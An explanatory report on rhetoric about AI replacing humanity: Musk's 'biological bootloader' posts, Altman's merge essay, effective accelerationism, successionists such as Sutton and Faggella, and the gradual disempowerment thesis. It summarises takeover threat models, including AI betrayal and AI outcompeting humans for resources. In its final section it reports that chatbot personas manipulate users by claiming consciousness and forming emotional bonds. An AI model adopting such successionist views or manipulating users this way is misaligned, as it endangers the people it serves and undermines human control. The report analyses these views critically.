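# Talk of human extinction and replacement by AI, and its effect on public trust and AI safety

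## What replacement rhetoric is and how it differs from warning of extinction

Replacement rhetoric is writing or speech that presents human beings as obsolete, as a temporary stage, or as a species that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace. For example, on 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and founder of the AI developer xAI, wrote on the social network X that carrying superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", meaning humanity. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) noted that many readers took the post to mean that machines should replace our species.

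A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts. It prepares the machine, loads the operating system and then stops. In *The Silicon Man*, an Arena essay on Musk's metaphor of humanity as a bootloader, Ginevra Lily Davis points out that the program may stay on the machine afterwards but is no longer active. The metaphor implies that machine intelligence needs us only to get started. It leaves open what happens to humans after that, and whether anyone should mind.

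People who talk about human extinction and replacement by AI may be warning that AI could end humanity, predicting that AI will replace it, or welcoming the prospect. Distinguishing these positions requires separate terms.

### The main terms

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Many accounts of how it would arrive rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. If people can build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing machines, that machine can design a better one still, and so on. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that people in many San Francisco circles discuss this as perhaps only a few months away.

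Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers or users intend. The worry is that a superintelligence could harm us without being hostile. Davis compares one that is indifferent to us with people who clear an ant colony to build a house.

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, succeed humanity, even if humans die out. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from Vox, in which the journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir". They therefore think it wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values. This conflicts with most AI safety work, which treats alignment as the goal.

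Torres, who with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for a group of futurist ideologies from transhumanism to longtermism, thinks the word "successionism" hides too much. According to Torres, most of Silicon Valley's futurists want to become humanity's successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers, rather than have autonomous machines push humanity aside. Some of them hope that ordinary humans would live on alongside these "posthumans", which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers that hope implausible, because biological humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. But this is a prediction about what posthumans would do. It does not show that everyone who hopes to merge with a machine wants humanity gone, so that hope alone does not make someone a successionist. Torres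 concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

In a handover, humanity survives but chooses to give AI control over its future. Teslo describes the result as a civilisation whose inhabitants live in comfort but no longer decide where it is going. Critics call support for this "handoverism", and safety researchers disagree among themselves about it.

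### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone choosing to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced that term for a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work, decisions and institutions. Earlier accounts of AI catastrophe mostly involved a sudden loss of control after a jump in AI abilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems, but gradual disempowerment could happen without either.

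According to this argument, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Payments for labour equal about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending equals around 70%. An economy that ignored what people want would soon be short of both workers and customers.

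If AI removes the need for people, it removes that protection too. A firm that insists on human oversight falls behind a rival that lets AI make its decisions faster. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion.

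Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher version of the outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy looks wealthy. That could end in extinction. Neither version requires anyone to want humanity gone, and each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. They also apply the word "alignment" to whole societies, where it means how far a system gives people what they want.

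Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario has society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, whereas historically people have repeatedly reinterpreted, resisted and redirected inventions. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that pressure in one part of society spills into the others, so a government trying to protect human workers must deal with companies that grow richer and more influential by replacing them. The disagreement is about whether opposition would form while people still had enough leverage for it to matter, and neither side has evidence that settles this.

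### Extinction warnings and the people who issue them

An extinction warning is a claim that AI may kill all humans, made to help prevent that outcome. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known example, a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

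The statement contains no probability, date or account of what might come after us. It does not present people as obsolete, so it is not replacement rhetoric. Some remarks are both warnings of extinction and replacement rhetoric. For example, when Musk first used the bootloader image, in 2014, he said he hoped it was wrong.

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some work on alignment, some test AI models for dangerous abilities or try to find out how they reach their answers, and others work on rules for companies and governments. Some are at universities, non-profit groups and government institutes; *Gradual Disempowerment* had contributors from Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and a British government research agency. Many others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose executives make the news with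 their remarks about the fate of humanity.

The overlap confuses outsiders. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that in October 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% while raising billions for xAI. Outsiders cannot tell from a chief executive's view of humanity's future what the company's safety staff think of it. They also cannot assume that a warning from inside a company is unaffected by the company's interests.

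### Expecting replacement and approving of it

Most statements on the subject can be sorted by whether the speaker expects AI to replace humanity, or at least to take charge in its place, and by whether the speaker approves.

| | Approves | Does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects it** | Davis, in Arena: building superintelligence could be humanity's purpose, since "man evolved to mine the silicon" | An employee of a large AI lab, whom Teslo quotes: rule by AI is "not my preferred outcome", but nobody can stop it now |
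| **Does not predict it** | People whom Teslo overheard: it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place | Signatories of the 2023 statement: extinction is a risk that the world should work to reduce |

The right-hand column includes both alarm and resignation, which differ in whether the speaker thinks the outcome is avoidable. A warning makes sense only if someone can still act on it. The lab employee described to Teslo a future of permanent human disempowerment under a benevolent AI. He disliked that future and offered no way to avoid it, but he thought it much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

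Many real statements don't fit neatly into the grid. In July 2026, Musk told The Economist that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). That forecast includes no judgment of whether the change would be good. The investor Peter Thiel presented the opposite difficulty in a New York Times interview quoted in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025). Asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated at length and then said yes, before explaining that he wants technology to let people change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres interprets this as contempt for humanity as it is. But a hesitation, a yes and a wish for transformation are too little evidence to count Thiel as a successionist.

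Approval of replacement can also be conditional. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, a podcast interview with the British astronomer, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". On that view, whether humans should step aside depends on whether the machines have experiences of their own, and scientists have no agreed test for that.

Predicting replacement can also lead to approving of it. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects successionist ideologies to spread because thinking about AI risk is painful, and these ideologies relieve the pain by presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Believing that replacement is inevitable offers comfort but doesn't imply approval, since a person can think it is bound to happen and still consider it a disaster. However, someone who has stopped looking for a way to prevent it may find it easier to call it good.

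### One sentence, several readings

The philosopher Nick Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". According to an essay by the writer Lê, excerpted by Mind Matters (2026), Land sees this prospect as joyous and thinks the best contribution humans can make is to get out of the way, although the line on its own reads like an extinction warning.

Musk's bootloader sentence has, over time, carried all three senses. In 2014 he called the idea increasingly probable and added "unfortunately", which made it a warning. When he repeated it in April 2025, he left out both the hope and the "unfortunately". Davis reads that second version as the words of a man who had given up, but also finds something like awe in it. By October 2026 the bootloader had a "success condition", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines".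 IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder account, in which Musk had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety.

On 1 December 2026, an interviewer for Tablet magazine asked Musk whether it would be a tragedy if humans were only a bootloader. In the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"), he answers that digital intelligence will vastly exceed biological intelligence, but that humans should not bow out. He argues that people should remain as a safety backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. This rather instrumental reason for keeping humans supports neither simple approval nor simple alarm. He gave it two months after the post, so it does not establish what he meant in October.

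Some critics think speakers' sincerity matters less than what they gain from such talk. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep the public safe from it. On this reading, warnings and celebrations serve the same end. Teslo spent three weeks among AI workers in San Francisco and came away convinced that their talk is sincere, not marketing. Both may be right about different people, and those who believe what they say can still profit from saying it.

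### Questions and evidence

How people interpret such talk can have consequences whether or not the talk is accurate. In Jedlička's example of a bank run, a financially sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He expects reactions to AI to depend similarly on what people believe is coming, as well as on what the technology does. This raises the questions of how replacement rhetoric spreads, how it affects public trust in AI developers, and how safety researchers have responded to it.

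There are several kinds of evidence. Essays, posts and interview transcripts show what someone said and when, but not how many others agree. Online traces such as view counts measure reach. Musk's October post had 5.61 million views and about 20,000 likes when Torres reproduced it, but those figures don't show what most viewers thought. Polls can show what a population believes at a given moment, and repeated polls can show a change, usually without showing why it happened. To find causes, researchers run experiments in which they show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers, though most such studies measure reactions only within minutes of reading. Public disputes show how people behave when jobs, money or laws are at stake, but so much else is going on that it is hard to trace the outcome to any one remark.

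## Who has welcomed or accepted replacement, in their own words

People welcomed the prospect of machine successors long before AI companies were widely known. The recorded statements range from a 1988 book to a symposium in New York in September 2025. Some people argued for the idea at length under their own names, while others' views are known only from someone else's memory of a conversation.

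### Two forerunners

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) a "postbiological" world in which our own "artificial progeny" have usurped the human race. He thought machines would become as complex as people within a century and eventually surpass anything we know. Much of human culture is already stored outside our genes, in libraries and computers. Moravec wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because they could then carry on that culture without us.

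He plainly expected replacement, and he seems to have approved of it. He wrote that what awaits us is "not oblivion", and he described the book as an argument for giving blind evolution better foresight. But he also complained that too much of what a person learns dies with the body, and he wrote of minds that seek immortality, whether they began as humans or as machines. The successors he imagined could therefore include former humans, which brings him close to the futurists who, according to Torres, want to become humanity's successors themselves. It is less clear what would happen to anyone who preferred to stay biological.

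In 2001, Hugo de Garis was leading a group at Starlab, a Brussels laboratory, that was trying to build an artificial brain. He called the machines he thought would eventually follow "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expected them to be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. He predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who oppose building them because artilects might exterminate us, and that the two sides would fight a war that killed billions.

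In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) asked himself which side he was on and answered that he was on both. He wrote that human extinction would be a tragedy, but one "less significant than not seeing the birth of the artilects". He considered a single true artilect worth a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and admitted that this view "sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms".

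De Garis's essay accepts extinction bluntly, but it is also a warning. He said he was raising the alarm so that humanity could stop the artilects in time if it chose to, and that a true Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with the work. He did not want the research to stop yet, because he thought brain-like computers would be too useful for the next 30 years or so. He also thought the rise of the artilect was probably inevitable. He belongs with those who both expect replacement and approve of it, though he approved with horror, preferring it on balance to the alternative.

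By 2008 he had moved to Xiamen University in China and added a third camp, the "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In *The Artilect War*, a conference paper with the same title as his 2005 book, he called himself "highly ambivalent". He wrote that he asked audiences at his talks to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out by them, and that the split was usually between 60/40 and 40/60.

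The votes may overstate support for a view most people would find repugnant, because the question was about accepting a risk. Someone could vote yes because they thought the danger was small or too far off to worry about. De Garis didn't say how many people voted, and all of them had just heard him speak on the subject.

### The quarrel at Musk's party

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone prejudiced in favour of his own species as a racist is in favour of a race.

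The main account comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was at the party. He published it two years later in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and journalists have repeated it since, including Frank Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Tegmark had by then co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk that Musk helped to fund, so he was closer to Musk's side of the argument than to Page's.

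If Tegmark's wording is accurate, Page expected digital life to come next and approved of it. "Next step" leaves open whether he thought humans would die out, live alongside the machines or merge with them. Later accounts often state his view more firmly. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes Page's position as being that we should let digital minds take over. That may well be what he meant, but it paraphrases a remembered conversation, so it is a poor basis for deciding what Page thinks about human extinction.

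### What effective accelerationism says about humans

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022, when an anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), also a pseudonym, published a list of its principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

Most of the list concerns thermodynamics, markets and the failings of central planning. Its best-known line about people is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, whether brain cells or computer chips. The two founders contrasted this with transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings. They added that some members, including Beff Jezos, consider themselves "post-humanists". They also said that consciousness will have to move to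 non-biological hardware to spread to the stars.

The founders dismissed attachment to the human form. They predicted that people will one day look back on human-centred views of intelligence much as we look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Keeping humanity as it is now, they said, would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure". They expected minds to leave biology behind and wanted to speed this up. But they did not propose that humans should die out, discuss whether AI might kill them, or say what should happen to the people already here.

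In late 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran the computing start-up Extropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) responded in *Based Beff Jezos and the accelerationists* that Verdon supports actions he himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and believes that would be good. Mowshowitz was "rather confident" that Verdon would accept this description.

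Several commenters on the post disputed it. One pointed out that Mowshowitz had relied on what Verdon's critics thought he believed, and quoted the 2022 principles instead. Another passed on a friend's defence of Verdon. The friend said Verdon did not expect AI to exterminate humanity, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less and because he trusted markets to keep AI beneficial. The friend added that if people died out for another reason, such as an asteroid or falling birth rates, e/acc supporters would be glad that AI survived. This is a much milder view than wanting AI to replace humanity.

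Verdon himself was milder still in a long interview about e/acc after the Forbes article, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He described e/acc as a movement of "viral optimism about the future" and said that "augmenting ourselves with machines" was the path forward. He named the concentration of AI in very few hands as one of the biggest existential risks. He said that when people told him AI would bring doom, he asked them for the probability of each step leading to it, and very often at least one step was highly unlikely. But he thought that AI systems would eventually have good ideas about how to steer civilisation, and that we should hear them out.

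This suggests that Verdon disagreed with Mowshowitz about facts as well as values, though it does not make him a defender of humanity as it is. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may want AI to go faster, and so may someone who thinks it is likely but acceptable, but only the second has accepted the end of the species. The 2022 principles are compatible with either view. They justify calling Verdon a posthumanist, his own word, but they do not show that he would be content for everyone to die.

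Samuel lists several admirers of the movement, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman once told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". These are signs of enthusiasm for fast technological progress, or in Altman's case perhaps only banter, but they don't show that any of the three wants AI to replace humanity.

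### Sutton and the "cheerful apocalyptics"

In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and not fear it. Sutton helped create reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by the author David A. Price about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton told Price that there is nothing sacred about human beings and that most species go extinct. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe for now, but may not always be. He said of our disappearance that if humanity were really "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". His approval was now conditional, and he didn't claim in that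 remark that the condition had been met.

Price was used to dividing AI leaders into optimists, who think alignment will be manageable, and "doomers", who want to pause before AI kills everyone. He was surprised to meet people who thought humanity might well lose its place to AI and asked what the big deal was. He considered this a niche view. Besides Sutton, he spoke to Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who champions succession, and Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley.

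Lanier, describing what he had heard from others, said that many AI researchers complain that people are too attached to their own species. By his account, they regard this attachment as a kind of "mind virus" and believe that "what we should do is get out of the way". His testimony is valuable because he knows the industry well, but it is a hostile summary of unnamed people's opinions, and none of them had the chance to correct it.

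Landymore's Futurism article, which summarises Price's essay, has a headline about industry figures "secretly hoping" that AI will wipe out humankind. The people quoted in it state their views openly, and most of them don't hope for that. Sutton would accept our disappearance under a condition, and Faggella has built a public career on his view.

### Faggella's "worthy successor"

Faggella hosts The Trajectory, the podcast on which Martin Rees discussed stepping aside for conscious machines. He thinks the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, meaning an AI so far beyond us in ability and moral value that we would want it to take our place. He doesn't think power alone would qualify an AI. He thinks consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame that humanity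 is carrying, and suggests that if a machine could carry it much further, we should let it.

He is impatient with people who want to preserve the species unchanged. He told Price, with an obscenity, that value in the universe will not always depend on "opposable thumbs". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. He told the audience that they could tie all their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". Vox published Samuel's report on the event in May 2026.

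Faggella approves of replacement more firmly than anyone else in the recent record, but his approval is conditional too. He would consider it a disaster if an AI with no conscious experience wiped us out. Like many AI safety researchers, he fears that we might build the wrong kind of AI, but he disagrees with most of them about what the right kind would be.

Samuel also reports that the idea attracts a mixed crowd. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Afterwards, some guests described themselves as transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. Not everyone accepted the label "AI successionist".

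A biologist there wanted AI to work out how to merge with us and then to control its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI models because they learn from human writing, and said, "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it".

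That remark is probably the clearest acceptance of extinction that any journalist has printed from someone at a leading AI developer. The researcher is anonymous because Samuel could attend only by agreeing to name nobody except the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell how senior he is or whether his work would bring extinction closer.

### How many people think this

No known survey has asked AI researchers or company staff whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. The closest large study is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It asked how likely they thought human extinction was but not whether they would mind, so a researcher who put the chance at 10% might fear that outcome or welcome it.

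Mowshowitz, citing unnamed surveys, wrote that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people who put the e/acc label in their Twitter profiles endorsed the view he attributed to Verdon. Even if that figure is right, it covers only self-declared supporters of one online movement, and it implies that most of them don't want humanity to die. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten referred in a comment to "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who find it acceptable for AI to supplant us. It is unclear where that number came from, and it shouldn't be relied on as an estimate.

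People who have spent time in the industry seem to have different impressions of how common support for replacement is. Lanier told Price that the number of believers is small. Samuel says successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Faggella, who has an incentive to exaggerate his support, told a guest at his symposium that they were in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with the guest's wish to keep AI as a tool.

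But these impressions can both be true if few people hold the view and some of them are influential. Lanier added that the believers "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises a similar argument by the writer Jasmine Sun, who studies Silicon Valley much as an anthropologist would. Sun argues that so few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs could affect decisions for the whole of civilisation.

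It is hard to show that those particular people are successionists. No one who has approved of replacement at length and under their own name runs a leading AI developer. Moravec and de Garis were academics. Sutton is revered in the field, but as Landymore notes, he isn't in charge of model design at a big technology company. Faggella is a market researcher, and Verdon's company makes computing hardware. Musk and Altman run leading developers and have both used the bootloader image, but neither has plainly said that humanity should die out. Almost all the evidence about people inside the companies comes from unnamed speakers.

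Samuel's conversation on the balcony shows that at least one researcher at a major developer accepts human extinction, and the people Teslo overheard in San Francisco make it unlikely that he is the only one. But anecdotes can't show how common the view is. A symposium about worthy successors will draw people who like the idea, and a reporter will remember a guest who is cheerful about human extinction better than one who is indifferent. Nor does everyone who attends agree. Brad Carson, the former member of Congress whom Faggella teased, had come to argue that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing.

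Social pressure could make acceptance of replacement look either rarer or more common than it is. Successionists know that most people find their view repugnant, as Samuel notes, so some may keep it to themselves. But according to Sun, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and start-ups there win attention with provocative slogans about replacing all human labour. Someone there might claim to be relaxed about extinction mainly to avoid sounding timid.

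An anonymous survey of staff at the leading developers would avoid some of these problems, but the results would depend heavily on the wording. De Garis asked his audiences about a risk, while Sutton approved of replacement only if humanity was holding the universe back, and Faggella only if the successor was conscious. A single yes-or-no question would not distinguish these positions. The survey would also need to separate them from support for a handover, which some AI safety researchers favour and successionists would consider too timid.

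## How the bootloader idea spreads online

Few people have argued under their own names that AI should replace humanity, but many more have repeated the word "bootloader". Musk first used the metaphor in 2014, and Altman, essayists, bloggers and critics have since passed it on, often changing its tone more than its wording.

### Musk's first version

On 3 August 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. According to Davis in Arena, Musk had about a million followers at the time. He was known for electric cars and rockets and did not yet have an AI company.

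Davis traces Musk's worry to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis replied that if the catastrophe was a hostile superintelligence, it could follow the colonists there. The word "just" in the tweet fits this history, since Musk objected only to the idea that building superintelligence was humanity's sole purpose.

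Six months later, in *Superinteligencias futuras*, Alvy (2015) posted a Spanish translation of the tweet as a stand-alone quotation in the memorable sayings section of the technology blog Microsiervos. "Boot loader" became "arranque biológico", roughly "biological start-up", which lost the image of a program that runs briefly and then stops. The translation kept the tweet's hope and its "unfortunately", so people who shared it at this stage were still sharing a warning.

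### Altman's "The Merge"

Altman took up the image in 2017, in a personal blog post called "The Merge". He had co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others two years earlier. He guessed that humans could either start up digital intelligence, as its biological bootloader, and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or find a way to merge with it successfully.

Musk had expressed a fear, whereas Altman presented a choice and recommended one option. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* quotes his solution, "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", made up of humans and machines. He thought this merging had begun a few years earlier, and gave phones' hold over people as an example, in a passage reproduced in Dazed's *Braaains*.

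Altman used "merge" loosely. According to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), it could start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot and go as far as uploading brains to the cloud. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to be uploaded.

In Altman's sentence, being a bootloader is the outcome to avoid, so anyone who quotes it as a wish for extinction reverses its meaning. Torres makes a subtler argument, which also appears in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, that Altman's good outcome would end the species too, because uploaded minds without bodies would no longer be human. That follows only if everyone uploads, and Altman left open the possibility that some people would decline or that merging could mean friendship with chatbots.

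Supporters and critics both helped spread the sentence. Dean Ball, who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, quoted it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, to support his view that people would probably need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world. Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, until he joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The think tank published a more sceptical essay, which likens Altman's single team to the Borg, the hive mind in Star Trek. Dazed, a fashion and culture magazine, used the sentence in an article about putting AI inside people's heads. Torres used it in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, to warn readers about the industry's plans for them.

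Altman has since become more reassuring. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". On 1 December he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an article proposing limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) points out that these limits would "evolve", and concludes that the article in effect proposes no limits.

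The idea of merging has persisted. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) announces that the company is backing a laboratory that works on brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. It presents them as a way to increase human ability and agency. Altman may have changed his mind about humanity's prospects since 2017, or he may only have changed how he talks about them to a public worried about its jobs.

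### From regret to instruction

Musk returned to the phrase on 2 April 2025, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He had dropped the hope, the "unfortunately" and the "just" from his earlier version. He also said he had "mentioned" the idea "several years ago", which presented an old fear as a forecast that was coming true. By then he owned the network he was posting on, had many more followers, and was building AI at xAI.

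*Stop Reading "Homo Deus." You Are Not the User*, posted on the blog MOAI Studio on 29 January 2026, goes further. The first issue of a newsletter on the "intelligence explosion", it argues against the idea, which it attributes to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that people will merge with AI and become gods. It says humanity's job was to build the machine's foundations and hand over. As evidence it offers power grids diverted from homes to data centres, the use of every book, song and image as training material, and the falling cost of intelligence. Even if all of that is true, it shows only that people are putting a great deal into AI, which doesn't mean they will have no place afterwards.

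The post also makes the metaphor harsher by misdescribing bootloaders. It says a bootloader is code that "gets wiped" once the real system is running, but bootloaders normally just become inactive. MOAI Studio's version therefore implies that humans will go extinct, rather than just become irrelevant, as Musk's version had implied. The post ends by saying that a bootloader should turn the computer on, "step aside, and let the real System take over".

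Someone shared the post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title "Humanity is the bootloader, not Homo Deus", but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it. A later copy of the listing appears to show one point and no comments. Every submission starts with one point, so probably nobody else voted for it.

Davis's essay, published in March 2026, had a better platform and a warmer tone. It closed *Silicon*, an anthology from Arena, a print magazine that celebrates American technology and industry. Davis quoted both of Musk's tweets and suggested that being a bootloader could give humanity a purpose, comparing it to the sacrifices that immigrants make for their children. Davis admires Musk, who had not yet presented the idea favourably himself.

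### The "success condition"

On 5 October 2026, Musk quoted a post from an account called ALX that said "Elon was calling it SI in 2014", SI being short for superintelligence. The post looks like a fan crediting Musk with using the term early. Musk added his line about carrying superintelligence to the stars as a "success condition".

This was the first of Musk's well-known bootloader posts in which he openly approved of the idea. He also gave machines a task that he had usually given to people. Davis describes Musk's original plan as taking human consciousness, a rare "light" in the universe, to other planets. But Musk may have meant something milder, that if humanity does turn out to be a bootloader, this would be the best way for that to go. He did not mention what would happen to people afterwards.

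Critics took the stronger reading. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and thrown it on "a sacrificial bonfire", and that his "endgame" was now clear. Gary Marcus shared Miller's post the same day, called the idea terrifying and added that Torres had long warned of it. On 10 October, Ball asked the investor Marc Andreessen and others on X whether they agreed with Musk that people were building a "successor species". That phrase does not appear in the 5 October post, and it is much more definite than "bootloader".

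The critics reached far fewer people on X than Musk did, judging by the figures Torres reproduced nine days after his post.

| Post | Views | Replies | Reposts | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 5 October | 5.61 million | 2,600 | 2,240 | 20,300 |
| Marcus, 5 October | 31,300 | 56 | 77 | 499 |
| Ball, 10 October | 37,800 | 25 | 5 | 311 |

Together, Marcus and Ball got about 1.2% as many views as Musk, so they can't have added much to the phrase's audience on X. But they may have had more influence on how journalists and newsletter readers understood it. News sites also reported on Musk's post directly. IBTimes UK did so within a day, with a headline saying that serving as a bootloader "Could Mean Success".

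In the Tablet interview in December, the interviewer raised the metaphor, and in 虎嗅网's translation Musk answered without repeating the word. He said the future he liked best was the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. The translator's original headline included both parts of his position, that humanity may be only a boot program but that he was still on "Team Human". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) led instead with his remark that people are gods to Tesla's Optimus robot. Readers who had seen only IBTimes UK's October and December headlines could easily have missed that he had said humans should not bow out.

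### What the numbers can show

X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and it can count the same person more than once. So the 5.61 million views could have come from far fewer people, many of whom scrolled past. The post did have a large audience, but the view count doesn't show whether those people understood the metaphor, let alone accepted it.

Likes are a little more informative, because someone has to press a button, but people also like posts that are funny or whose author they admire. Musk received about one like for every 276 views and Marcus about one for every 63. Marcus's post probably went mostly to people who had chosen to follow him, while Musk's reached a much broader and less interested public, so these ratios don't show that Marcus's opinion was four times as popular.

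Musk also has more followers than anyone else on X, so several million views may be ordinary for him. Someone would have to compare the post with his others from the same week to find out whether the bootloader metaphor attracted unusual attention.

View counts also don't show whether other people adopted the idea. No known study has measured how often people use "bootloader" in this sense, or successionist language in general, on X, Reddit or other forums. Such a study would need to collect posts over several years, remove the many about actual computers, and have readers sort the rest into warnings, predictions and expressions of approval. Without one, the history of the phrase depends on the versions people thought worth quoting. MOAI Studio's post is a useful exception because it got little response, as most attempts to start an idea online presumably do.

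### Versions written by AI

AI systems can now write and spread such material themselves. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025, Kulveit discusses chatbot "personas", the characters that a model adopts in conversation. He argues that where nobody moderates them, the personas that last are those that persuade users to help them, for instance by claiming to be conscious or by forming an emotional bond. These personas often talk about a partnership between humans and AI and offer grand theories of history.

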